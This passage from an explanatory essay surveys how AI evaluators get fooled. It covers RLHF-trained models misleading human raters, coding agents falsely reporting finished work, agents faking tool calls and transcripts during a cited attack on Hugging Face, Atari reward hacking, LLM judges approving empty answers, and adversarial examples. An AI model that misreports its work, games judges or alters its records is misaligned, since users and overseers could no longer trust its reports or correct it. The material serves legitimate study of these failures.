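Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to be the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so training the model most likely changed what they believed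 about the answers rather than the standard they applied.

The evaluators could in principle have found most of what they needed by reading the passage carefully or testing the program thoroughly, but they ran out of time. Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024, and did not test how the effect changes with more capable evaluators.

### Claims of finished work

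Coding agents now work for hours while nobody watches the steps, and users often read only the final report. Several studies from 2026 measure how often these reports are wrong, but they define errors differently.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares an agent's claim with the final state of the environment. A false success is a run in which the agent says it has completed the task but the database shows otherwise, as when an airline agent announces a $686 refund that it never issued. In 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families, agents failed 1,730 times, and 616 of those failures (35.6%, or about 6% of all runs) were false successes. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for the best model family to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

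The kind of task made an even larger difference. False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system. Independent checking may discourage false claims, though Advani cautions that one domain of this kind can't establish the cause. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, false successes made up 75.8% of the failed runs in which the agent had recorded an explicit verdict on its own work, but those runs used much older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo.

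In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) define an agent as overclaiming if its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks agents to review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to state how they scoped the review. The files fit within every tested model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so the task, though long, is feasible.

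The twelve models left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, where a file counted as read if the model saw even one line unique to it. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% included an explicit claim of completeness, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% disclosed it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, misleading.

The ranking of models can reverse depending on whether failing to mention that a review was incomplete counts as misleading. Grok 4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%, while Opus 5 had no such runs. Counting both kinds, Grok misled in about 76% of its incomplete runs and Opus 5 in 59%, the lowest rate of any model. An evaluator who assumes a review is complete unless told otherwise will be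 misled in both cases, as the user with the silent installation log is.

False claims of completeness also hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they warned their users. These rates shouldn't be generalised to all agent work. The study used only five scenarios, which Smyth and colleagues made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

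The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). The researchers sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the evidence contradicted it or if it went beyond what the agent's records established.

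This definition covers more than fooled observations. An unsupported claim may turn out to be true, and an evaluator who learned the facts would then have no reason to lower the score. Some false claims are also minor. One agent created the new task files correctly but reported that the list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had grown to 10.

Many unfaithful reports accompany real work. Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of a task. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request (proposed code change) that the user wanted updated still lacked it. Users needed an average of 4.3 further turns to deal with a challenged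 claim.

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested what models do when a prompt calls for a tool they don't have. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided inventing results in 35.1% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 26.0% and Mythos Preview in 84.8%. The earlier models often wrote fake commands and outputs as if a real program had run.

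Digital Applied's company blog post *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a later Anthropic system card for a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This second-hand figure suggests a large improvement, but the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. In OverclaimBench, Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of all its runs.

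Training can only reinforce false reports if evaluators reward them, and some evidence suggests that AI judges do. Advani tested five models as judges of the customer-service runs. None distinguished false successes from real ones well, even with the full task specification, and confident closing language made a judge more likely to consider a task complete whether it was or not. Yang and colleagues cite the Qwen-AgentWorld system, in which a model trained to predict tool outputs learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. This raised its scores from a judge but not its accuracy. But in another experiment they cite, fixed persuasive responses that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a GPT-4 model.

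### Unintended falsehoods

None of these measurements requires proof that an agent meant to deceive. An evaluator who credits unfinished work awards the same undeserved points whether the agent lied, guessed or made an honest mistake, and would withdraw them after learning the facts. An unintended falsehood therefore still fools the evaluator's observations, though the remedy may differ.

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to repair a database with missing tables. It added code to create them and told the user that the tables would now exist. But its routine discarded every command because each chunk of code began with a comment, and the agent discovered this only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. Nothing in the case suggests that the agent knew its claim was false, so training it to report its beliefs honestly would have done little. Testing the repair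 before reporting it would have exposed the fault.

In OverclaimBench, the agent's context includes a record of the files it opened, so a grader can check the agent's report against that record without further investigation. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training might have produced the overclaiming. Graders may have been unable to distinguish finished work from a convincing claim, and so rewarded the claim. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Letting graders inspect the agent's actions would help with the first problem but not the second, because those graders would have found nothing wrong. To address the second, developers would need to add tasks that take more effort to finish.

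Smyth and colleagues did not test which explanation is right, but they cite OpenAI's view that its earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't show that the training had no effect, because there is no comparable measurement from before the change.

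Methods that detect deception deliberately trained into a model may also miss deception that training produces unintentionally. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier meant to detect signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing.

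Some false statements fall between an honest mistake and a plan to deceive. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no long-horizon strategic deception. But it also describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false. In those cases, the falsehood comes from whoever wrote the instructions.

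Comparing an agent's report with its transcript may not be enough to detect deliberate deception, because the agent can falsify the transcript too. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with ways to alter them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, so the incident involved tampering as well as false reporting.

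## Outcomes seen correctly and scored wrongly

An evaluator can identify exactly what happened and still give a bad outcome a high score. The error is then entirely in how it values the outcome, so better cameras, logs or reports can't reduce it. By contrast, an agent that fakes its transcript loses its undeserved points once the evaluator detects the fake. Errors of valuation are hard to identify in practice, especially when the evaluator is a neural network that can't explain its scores.

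### The frozen Atari reward models

The Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce is the classic example of an agent learning to exploit a reward model. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games without giving them the game score. The agents first imitated an expert's recorded play and then learned from a reward model. The reward model was a small neural network that took in four shrunken greyscale images, covering about a quarter of a second of play, and produced one number. Ibarz and colleagues blacked out the score display so that the network couldn't read it.

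An annotator provided the training data by comparing pairs of 1.7-second clips. In most runs the annotator was a program that selected whichever clip earned more game points, so its standard was correct by construction. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest spread over 50 million steps of play.

This worked fairly well as long as new comparisons kept arriving. Agents averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye, compared with 106,000, 4,640 and 42,500 for agents trained on the true score. Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although having a finished reward model from the first step should have made learning easier, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's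 Revenge and Private Eye. The results for these agents are shown in graphs, without exact scores. In one run of each of these three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes what some agents from this study did, but doesn't specify whether they trained on frozen models. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and never caught him.

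Ibarz and colleagues think the reward models were exploitable because they timed rewards imprecisely. A clip lasts 25 steps, and the training method compares only the clips' total rewards. Suppose a clip ends with the player taking a key worth 1 point. A reward model that gives 1 point for the final step fits the comparison as well as one that gives 0.04 for each of the 25 steps. The two also give the same total on a normal run through the level, because the player passes through those steps once. But an agent that stops just before the key can collect 0.04 per step indefinitely. After 1,000 steps it has 40 points, compared with 1 for taking the key.

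An experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) suggests that freezing a reward model does harm only when the model has errors to exploit. The researchers froze the model after an initial training phase and kept training the agent on it. True performance collapsed in an environment called Absent Supervisor. Elsewhere, one run went badly wrong, with a predicted return far above anything the agent could have earned, but the average over all runs barely changed. The agent learned normally where the frozen model had already captured the true reward.

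### Misreading the screen or misvaluing the play

It is unclear which error the Atari reward models made. The images came straight from the game software, so there was no tampering. The network may have failed to distinguish a player on the top rung from a player taking the key, or it may have distinguished them and scored the ladder too highly.

The reward alone doesn't show whether the network misidentified the outcome or misvalued it. Suppose the network gives the top rung 0.9 points. That score could reflect a 90% probability that the player is taking a key worth 1 point, or certainty that the player is on the ladder, with the ladder valued at 0.9. A person who held the first belief would lower the score if told that the player has no key in hand. But the network only turns pixels into a number. It has no separate beliefs that someone could correct without changing its values.

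Researchers can find out which parts of a screen affect a reward model's output by covering them. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) did this with Atari games. In Breakout, the reward model attended to the ball, and removing the score display made no difference. In Seaquest, removing the display made the output noisy, which suggests that the model had been relying on it. Such tests cannot distinguish a network that misreads a ladder from one that recognizes it but overvalues it, because the output of both would depend on the ladder.

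A more informative test would look inside the network for a signal that tracks whether the player has taken the key. If the signal stayed off at the top rung while the reward stayed high, the network would seem to have processed the screen correctly but scored the play wrongly. But a network this small, trained only to predict comparisons, may contain no such signal, and then there is no answer to whether it misread the screen or misscored the play. Missing evidence may also contribute to the error, because a network that receives only a quarter of a second of play can't distinguish a player who has just reached the rung from one who has stood there for an hour.

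The question is easier to answer when people are the evaluators. In some of the runs, contractors rather than a program compared the clips. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive.

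The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs, but these mistakes probably don't explain the results in Pong and Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of mislabelling by adding errors to the annotation program's labels at various rates. Errors at the contractors' rate seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in most games. The contractors therefore probably saw the Pong and Breakout clips correctly and wanted something other than points.

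Even when an annotator sees everything and judges it by the right standard, their comparisons can produce a reward model with the wrong values, because a comparison doesn't record how much better one clip is. A clip worth 10 points loses to a clip worth 11 and to a clip worth 100, and the label is the same both times. In Seaquest, the player shoots enemies and also rescues divers by bringing them to the surface. The agent never learned to surface and scored about 500, while an agent trained on the true score reached 12,400. Ibarz and colleagues blame this partly on comparisons that didn't capture how much more a full rescue is worth, and partly on their decision to hide the ends of games from the agent.

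### Means scored as ends

In reinforcement learning, the reward of a state is what it is worth in itself, and its value also includes the reward a good player can expect to collect afterwards. For a player about to take the key, being at the top of the ladder has high value but earns no reward. Marklund and colleagues, whose paper later appeared at the AI conference AAAI, show that mixing even a little value into a reward function can produce the worst possible behaviour.

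The example has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 per step at the instrumental goal, and M at the terminal goal. At each step, the agent can move or stay. If it tries to leave the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε. If it moves from there, it goes straight to the terminal goal, and from the terminal goal it always returns to the common state.

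The best policy is always to move. A round then takes an average of 1/ε steps in the common state and one step in each of the other states, and earns M − 1 points. The average reward per step is

r\* = (M − 1)/(1/ε + 2) = ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a round takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which loses 1 point per step forever.

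The values here are relative to the common state. At the terminal goal, the agent collects 100 points and uses up one step, which is worth 0.97 on average, so the value is 99.03. At the instrumental goal, the agent first loses 1 point and uses up another step, so the value is 99.03 − 1 − 0.97 = 97.06. The instrumental goal therefore has the lowest reward of the three states but almost as much value as the terminal goal.

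Now let the agent train on a mixture of the true reward r and the value V:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. They also allow someone to rescale r̂ or add a constant, since neither changes which policy is best. The instrumental goal now pays −(1 − β) + 97.06β, or 98.06β − 1. Write r̂₁, r̂₂ and r̂₃ for what the mixture pays in the common state, at the instrumental goal and at the terminal goal. Staying at the instrumental goal beats moving on when

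r̂₂ > (r̂₁ + εr̂₃)/(1 + ε)

The common state still gives a reward of 0 and the terminal goal still gives about 100, so the right-hand side is about 0.99. The agent stays put once 98.06β − 1 exceeds 0.99, which happens when the conflation β reaches about 2%.

| Conflation | Mixed reward per step, always moving | Mixed reward per step, staying at the instrumental goal | True reward per step after optimization |
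|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | −1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1.00 |

With 2% conflation, the agent still behaves perfectly. Slightly above that, its true reward drops abruptly from 0.97 per step to the lowest average any policy can get, so a developer who checked the agent at 2% would have no warning of the drop.

Two features of the environment make it so sensitive. The agent can only rarely visit the high-reward state, and it can stay indefinitely in a state with high value but poor reward. Montezuma's Revenge has both features, because the game ends when the player completes the level, while the ladder is always available. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their three-state example any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof requires M to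 be greater than 9/β², or 10,000 for a conflation of 3%, though an M of 100 was enough in the calculation above.

Conflation can arise because people look ahead when they choose. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. Suppose a person compares two possible next states, A and B, and prefers the one with better prospects. In the usual statistical model, the chance that they choose A depends on V(A) − V(B). Standard training models this chance using the difference in reward, so it fits r̂(A) − r̂(B) to V(A) − V(B). With enough comparisons between single steps, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant (100% conflation). In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this produces the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the reward learned from them is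 a mixture of reward and value.

This explanation doesn't fully fit the Atari runs in which a program chose between clips, because the program counted only points already earned. Imprecise timing could have had a similar effect by shifting reward to the steps before a success. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues also added automatic labels that preferred clips of the expert to clips of the agent's early play, when it had only imitated the expert. Those labels may have taught the network to reward places that experts pass through, even if they score no points there.

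Rewarding an agent for progress can speed up learning considerably, and Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Ng and others for adding such rewards without changing which policies are best. But careless versions can fail as they did with the boat in Coast Runners. In a 1998 experiment, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle towards a goal learned to circle the goal instead. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns from transcripts to assign reward for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would leave and bring no more reward, so the therapist keeps asking for one more minute.

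The mathematical result covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments, but they concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions. They don't measure how often real reward functions come close to meeting it.

In the example, the reward function receives the exact state, so no further fact could change its score and the whole error is misvaluation. But the person whose choices trained the reward function approves of the agent standing on the ladder because they expect it to take the key next. They would withdraw their approval if they learned that it would stand there forever. If that person is the evaluator, the failure therefore counts as a fooled observation.

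### Judges that accept empty answers

When an AI system answers a question, the text is often the whole outcome, and a judge that receives the text sees all of it. Even then, language models used as judges sometimes approve answers with no content.

When a training run collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered that the judge was marking answers correct even when they contained no solution, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was supposed to reward the model's answers when they matched reference answers. The model's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and many consisted only of an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:".

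The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general reasoning. Each judge saw the question, the correct reference answer and a response, and had to decide whether the response was right. The ten responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six stock openings in four languages. None of them contained an answer, so every approval was an error.

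| Judge | Average share approved | Highest share for any one string and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |

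These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. There are also large differences between subjects that the averages don't show. Claude 4 Sonnet approved a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in a high-school mathematics set, but to none in a set of factual and common-sense questions. It averaged 28.2% on competition mathematics and 4.7% on primary-school arithmetic, whereas GPT-4o averaged 3.6% on competition mathematics and 21.5% on arithmetic.

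Ordinary quality checks would miss the problem. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet it approved two thirds of the empty responses. Normal test sets contain few blank answers, but a training algorithm that happens on one will keep producing them as long as the judge rewards them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts helped Qwen2.5-72B somewhat, lowering its average to 50.9%, but raised the rate for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

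Withholding the question worked much better. On primary-school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B approved 87.6% of the empty responses when it was given the question and none when it was given only the response and the reference answer. On general reasoning, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing information shouldn't have helped if the judge's problem was a lack of evidence. Perhaps it checked the reference answer against the question, found that they matched and approved. In that case, it misread the evidence about what the response contained, even though it had the full text.

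*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar surprise. When the researchers removed the question from a judge that already had no source material, its balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.645 to 0.790. They had predicted a fall. In another test, letting three judges see the source raised their F1 scores, which combine missed errors and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, from around 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48. Lack of evidence thus explained some of the judges' mistakes, but they still made many when they could see the source.

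Advani found similar results when testing judges on customer-service runs. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification barely changed its score at recognising false successes, from 0.640 to 0.632, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the judges compared false successes with honest failures, they scored 0.18 to 0.30, far worse than guessing, because they rated the honest failures as worse. On AppWorld, where agents write no closing message, the judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of finished work, even when the actions had changed nothing.

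A judge could favour long runs because it wrongly infers that the work is complete or because it gives marks for effort, and the scores would be the same either way. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to tell the judge that a particular run changed nothing and see whether the judge lowers the score. A task specification or checklist isn't enough, since the judge would still have to work out for itself that the run changed nothing.

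*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, with a human committee and another language model both grading the answers. The automated examiner gave too much credit for length and correct legal style, and sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as close to a pass. The committee found the flaws in the same text, so the evidence was available to the automated examiner. It warned that a flawed answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and worried that such answers would fool inexperienced lawyers. A lawyer who relies on a flawed argument has misread the evidence, and would drop the argument once a colleague pointed out the flaw. An examiner that rewards style misjudges the answer, because it would still give marks for style after the flaw was pointed out.

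### A replica diamond

Suppose the thief in the vault leaves a glass replica on the stand. The camera feed is live, the angle is good and the image accurately shows what is there. The owner looks at the screen and gives the outcome a 10. When someone tells her that the stone is glass, she changes the score to 0. She was fooled, and all 10 points of the error come from missing evidence, with none from tampering or wrong valuation.

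Now suppose that an automated evaluator scores the same image, and that it counts glass replicas of the right shape as diamonds. It also gives a 10, and it still gives a 10 when told that the stone is glass. The split is 0 + 0 + 10. The stone, the image, the score and the owner's loss are all unchanged, but the failure is now a misjudged outcome.

A fair test for telling the two cases apart should describe the stone without using the disputed word "diamond". Either evaluator can accept "The stone is glass" as a fact. "That is not a diamond" would give the owner new information, but to an evaluator that counts replicas as diamonds, it is either false or an instruction to change its standard.

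The true value also depends on whom the system should serve. An owner who only wants something sparkling to show visitors might be content with glass. The outcome would then be worth 10 to her, and neither evaluator would have made an error. Similarly, an agent seeking money may or may not count counterfeit notes toward its goal.

There may be no fact about which concept an image-based reward model has. If all its training photographs showed real diamonds or empty stands, "diamond" and "anything that looks like a diamond" fit the data equally well. If replicas look different from real diamonds in some way, researchers could teach the model a new standard by adding low-scored photographs of replicas and retraining it, but this would not reveal whether the old standard included replicas.

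## Which failure the adversarial-example analogy describes

An evaluator that gives a glass replica full marks resembles an image classifier that mislabels an altered picture, so the replica can be called an adversarial example, but that term covers several different faults. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argues that it stands for a series of model limitations, some perhaps still undiscovered. Two questions help to separate them: whether the change is made to the scene itself or to the data after capture, and whether it alters the model's answer or the correct answer.

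### Altered files and altered objects

An image classifier takes an image's pixels and gives a probability to each label on a fixed list. During training, an algorithm works out how a small change to each of the classifier's parameters would affect its error. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post, explains that an attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels. The attacker then slightly darkens some pixels and slightly lightens others, in the combination that raises the error fastest. People see no difference, but the classifier may confidently give the image an absurd label.

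Suppose someone alters a photo of a panda after it is taken, and the classifier now labels it a gibbon. The alteration affects only the photo, not the panda itself.

Such changes are often fragile, because a new viewing angle, different light or camera noise can undo them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out to make changes that survive. They looked for an altered picture x′ that works on average over many random transformations t, by maximising

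average over t of [log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original picture, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, d measures the visible difference, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises that difference. Athalye and colleagues first tried this on 1,000 flat images, with a random wrong label for each. They tested every image under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness and noise. The classifier's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 0.9%, and it gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time.

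They then treated photography as the transformation. The search now adjusted the colour pattern on a solid object, and each t simulated a viewpoint, lighting, camera noise and the inaccuracies of a colour 3D printer. They printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make the classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, gave it another wrong label 16 times, and labelled it a turtle twice. It labelled an ordinary printed turtle correctly every time. A printed baseball designed to pass for an espresso did so in 59 of 100 photographs.

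The photographs of the turtle were accurate and unaltered, and the classifier also got most photographs from other angles wrong.

The classifier in these tests dates from 2015. A much larger image model, discussed in the comments on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, has an 87% preference for shape over texture, fairly close to people's 96%. One commenter expects adversarial examples for such models to look less strange to people, but not to disappear.

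### Changing the answer or changing the truth

In both the panda and turtle examples, the classifier's output changed although the correct label stayed the same. The correct label can also change while the classifier's output stays the same.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define both types. Write c(x) for the classifier's label for an image x, and h(x) for the label people would give it. Start from an image that the classifier gets right, so c(x) = h(x), and let x\* be an altered version in which the pixels have changed by at most ε. Then x\* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if

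c(x\*) ≠ c(x) and ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε

The definition assumes that so small a change leaves the true label alone. By contrast, x\* is an invariance-based adversarial example if

c(x\*) = c(x), h(x\*) ≠ h(x), h(x\*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε

The symbol ⊥ marks images that people can't label. If these images weren't excluded, an attacker could scribble over a digit until nobody could read it and count this as a success.

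Tramèr and colleagues made invariance-based examples from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into what people saw as a 5, but overly invariant classifiers still labelled it a 3. For each digit, their program searched the collection for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, then altered the original to look more like that image within the permitted limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

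When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The researchers gave these images to a classifier whose designers had proved that, for 87% of the ordinary test images, no change within the same limit could move it from the correct label. It kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, as the proof would suggest, but it matched the labels people now gave for only 63% of them and 12% of the handmade images. The proof is sound, but it guarantees the original label even when the change has turned the digit into a different one.

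Building a classifier to resist small changes to an image can make it more likely to disagree with people when such a change alters their answer. On images where a program had changed a small number of pixels and people had changed their answer, an undefended classifier agreed with people 80% of the time. Five classifiers built to resist small changes agreed between 27% and 58% of the time.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much an image has changed to a person. Tramèr and colleagues show that replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change a photograph by the same total amount as a random pattern that people can't see. A classifier that ignores every change of that size misses the pineapple, but one that responds to them may also be affected by the random pattern. A measure that always placed images of the same kind closer together than images of different kinds would remove this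 conflict, but constructing one is as hard as the whole classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

Ordinary tests don't reveal excessive invariance, because the test images come from the same curated dataset as the training images. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, although it presumably wouldn't for digits in general. A classifier can rely on such a clue and still score well until someone changes the digit and leaves the clue in place.

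An earlier experiment shows that the ignored evidence can be present inside the network. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built a classifier that converts an image into a long list of numbers, computes the label from some of them and ignores the rest. The conversion loses no information, so any such list can be converted back into an image. The researchers combined the numbers that determine the label from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 label probabilities as the first. On ordinary photographs, the classifier's error rate was 29.5%, within the range of 24.7% to 30.4% for the standard networks they listed.

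In a simpler test, the same kind of network had to tell points on a small sphere from points on a larger one. It reached 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could move a point from the smaller sphere to the larger one without changing the network's answer. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the first one ignored, didn't have this weakness, so the evidence the first classifier failed to use had reached the network.

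Jacobsen and colleagues also observe that, without a limit on the size of the change, one input can belong to both types:

x\* = x₁ + Δ₁, with c(x\*) ≠ c(x₁) and h(x\*) = h(x₁)

x\* = x₂ + Δ₂, with c(x\*) = c(x₂) and h(x\*) ≠ h(x₂)

The classifier labels a photograph of the printed turtle a rifle. This photograph is a sensitivity-based example when compared with one of an ordinary turtle, because the label has changed although the object is still a turtle. If the comparison is with a photograph of a real rifle, the example is invariance-based, because the classifier still answers "rifle" when the object is now a turtle. The type depends on which photograph is the starting point, but the classifier makes the same mistake about the turtle in both cases.

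### Adversarial examples in the error equation

A score's error can come from tampering, missing or misread evidence, or wrong valuation. These categories apply to a single score, so they don't depend on a starting point. Cases from earlier sections show that both types of adversarial example can involve any of the three errors.

| | Tampering | Missing or misread evidence | Wrong valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
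| Score changes, true value stays | Fake diamonds taped to the lens | The printed turtle | An exam answer padded with legal style, if the examiner gives marks for style |
| True value changes, score stays | Looped footage during a theft | A glass replica that fools the owner | A glass replica, scored by an evaluator that counts glass as diamond |

The type of exploit affects whether training reinforces it. A sensitivity-based exploit raises the score, so training reinforces it. An invariance-based exploit gets the same score as a good outcome would, so an agent gains only if the bad outcome is easier to reach. For example, leaving a replica on the stand may take less work than keeping the real diamond safe.

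It is tempting to say that the classic adversarial example is always misread evidence. To test this, suppose a robot earns 10 points for returning a missing rifle to its rack. A classifier labels a photograph of the rack, and a separate rule awards the points if the label is "rifle". The robot puts the printed turtle there. The camera is honest, and anyone who gave the rule the correct label would get a 0. With a true value of 0, the split is

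10 − 0 = 0 + 10 + 0

The error comes entirely from misread evidence. The calculation is possible because recognition and scoring are separate steps, so a person can correct the recognition and leave the scoring unchanged. The Atari reward models did not separate these steps, so the same calculation might not be possible for an adversarial input to one of them.

Now suppose the robot puts an ordinary turtle on the rack and alters the image file on its way to the classifier. Through an intact channel, the classifier would have recognised the turtle and the robot would have earned nothing. The split becomes

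10 − 0 = 10 + 0 + 0

Under the equation, the whole error counts as tampering, even though the classifier is making much the same mistake as before. In many experiments, however, the file is a test picture with no scene behind it, so the classifier is judging the file itself. The channel then delivers the file faithfully, and the error again counts as misread evidence. By this accounting, the claim holds for altered objects and test pictures, but not for files that someone alters in transit.

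Even that exception differs from the looped footage in the vault. The loop would fool the most careful viewer because it contains no trace of the theft, whereas the altered file still plainly shows a turtle. Restoring the file would bring the score down to 0, but so would using a classifier that read the file as people do. The equation assigns the error to tampering only because it compares the two states of the channel first. Everitt and colleagues define tampering by whether the observation still depends properly on the features that matter, which gives a less clear result. If someone replaced the turtle with a hat, a person would see a hat in the altered file, so most of that dependence is intact.

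None of these versions is a case of wrong valuation, because the label "rifle" is a claim about what is on the rack, and the rule for awarding points gives none for turtles.

### Gaming and tampering

Leike and colleagues distinguish gaming from tampering, and they class adversarial inputs to a reward model as gaming. Tampering means interfering with the reward model's observations, the feedback that trains it, the code that runs it or the memory that stores the reward. Their example of tampering with code is Super Mario World, in which a player can execute arbitrary code through moves in the game. An agent could in theory use this to raise its own score. In 2018, they thought the existing examples of tampering were somewhat contrived.

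They separate gaming from tampering because they expect the remedies to differ. A better reward model can in principle solve gaming, while tampering may require stronger protection of the feedback and of the software and hardware around the model. The printed turtle would be gaming, which calls for a better classifier, and the altered file would be tampering, which calls for a more secure path from the camera.

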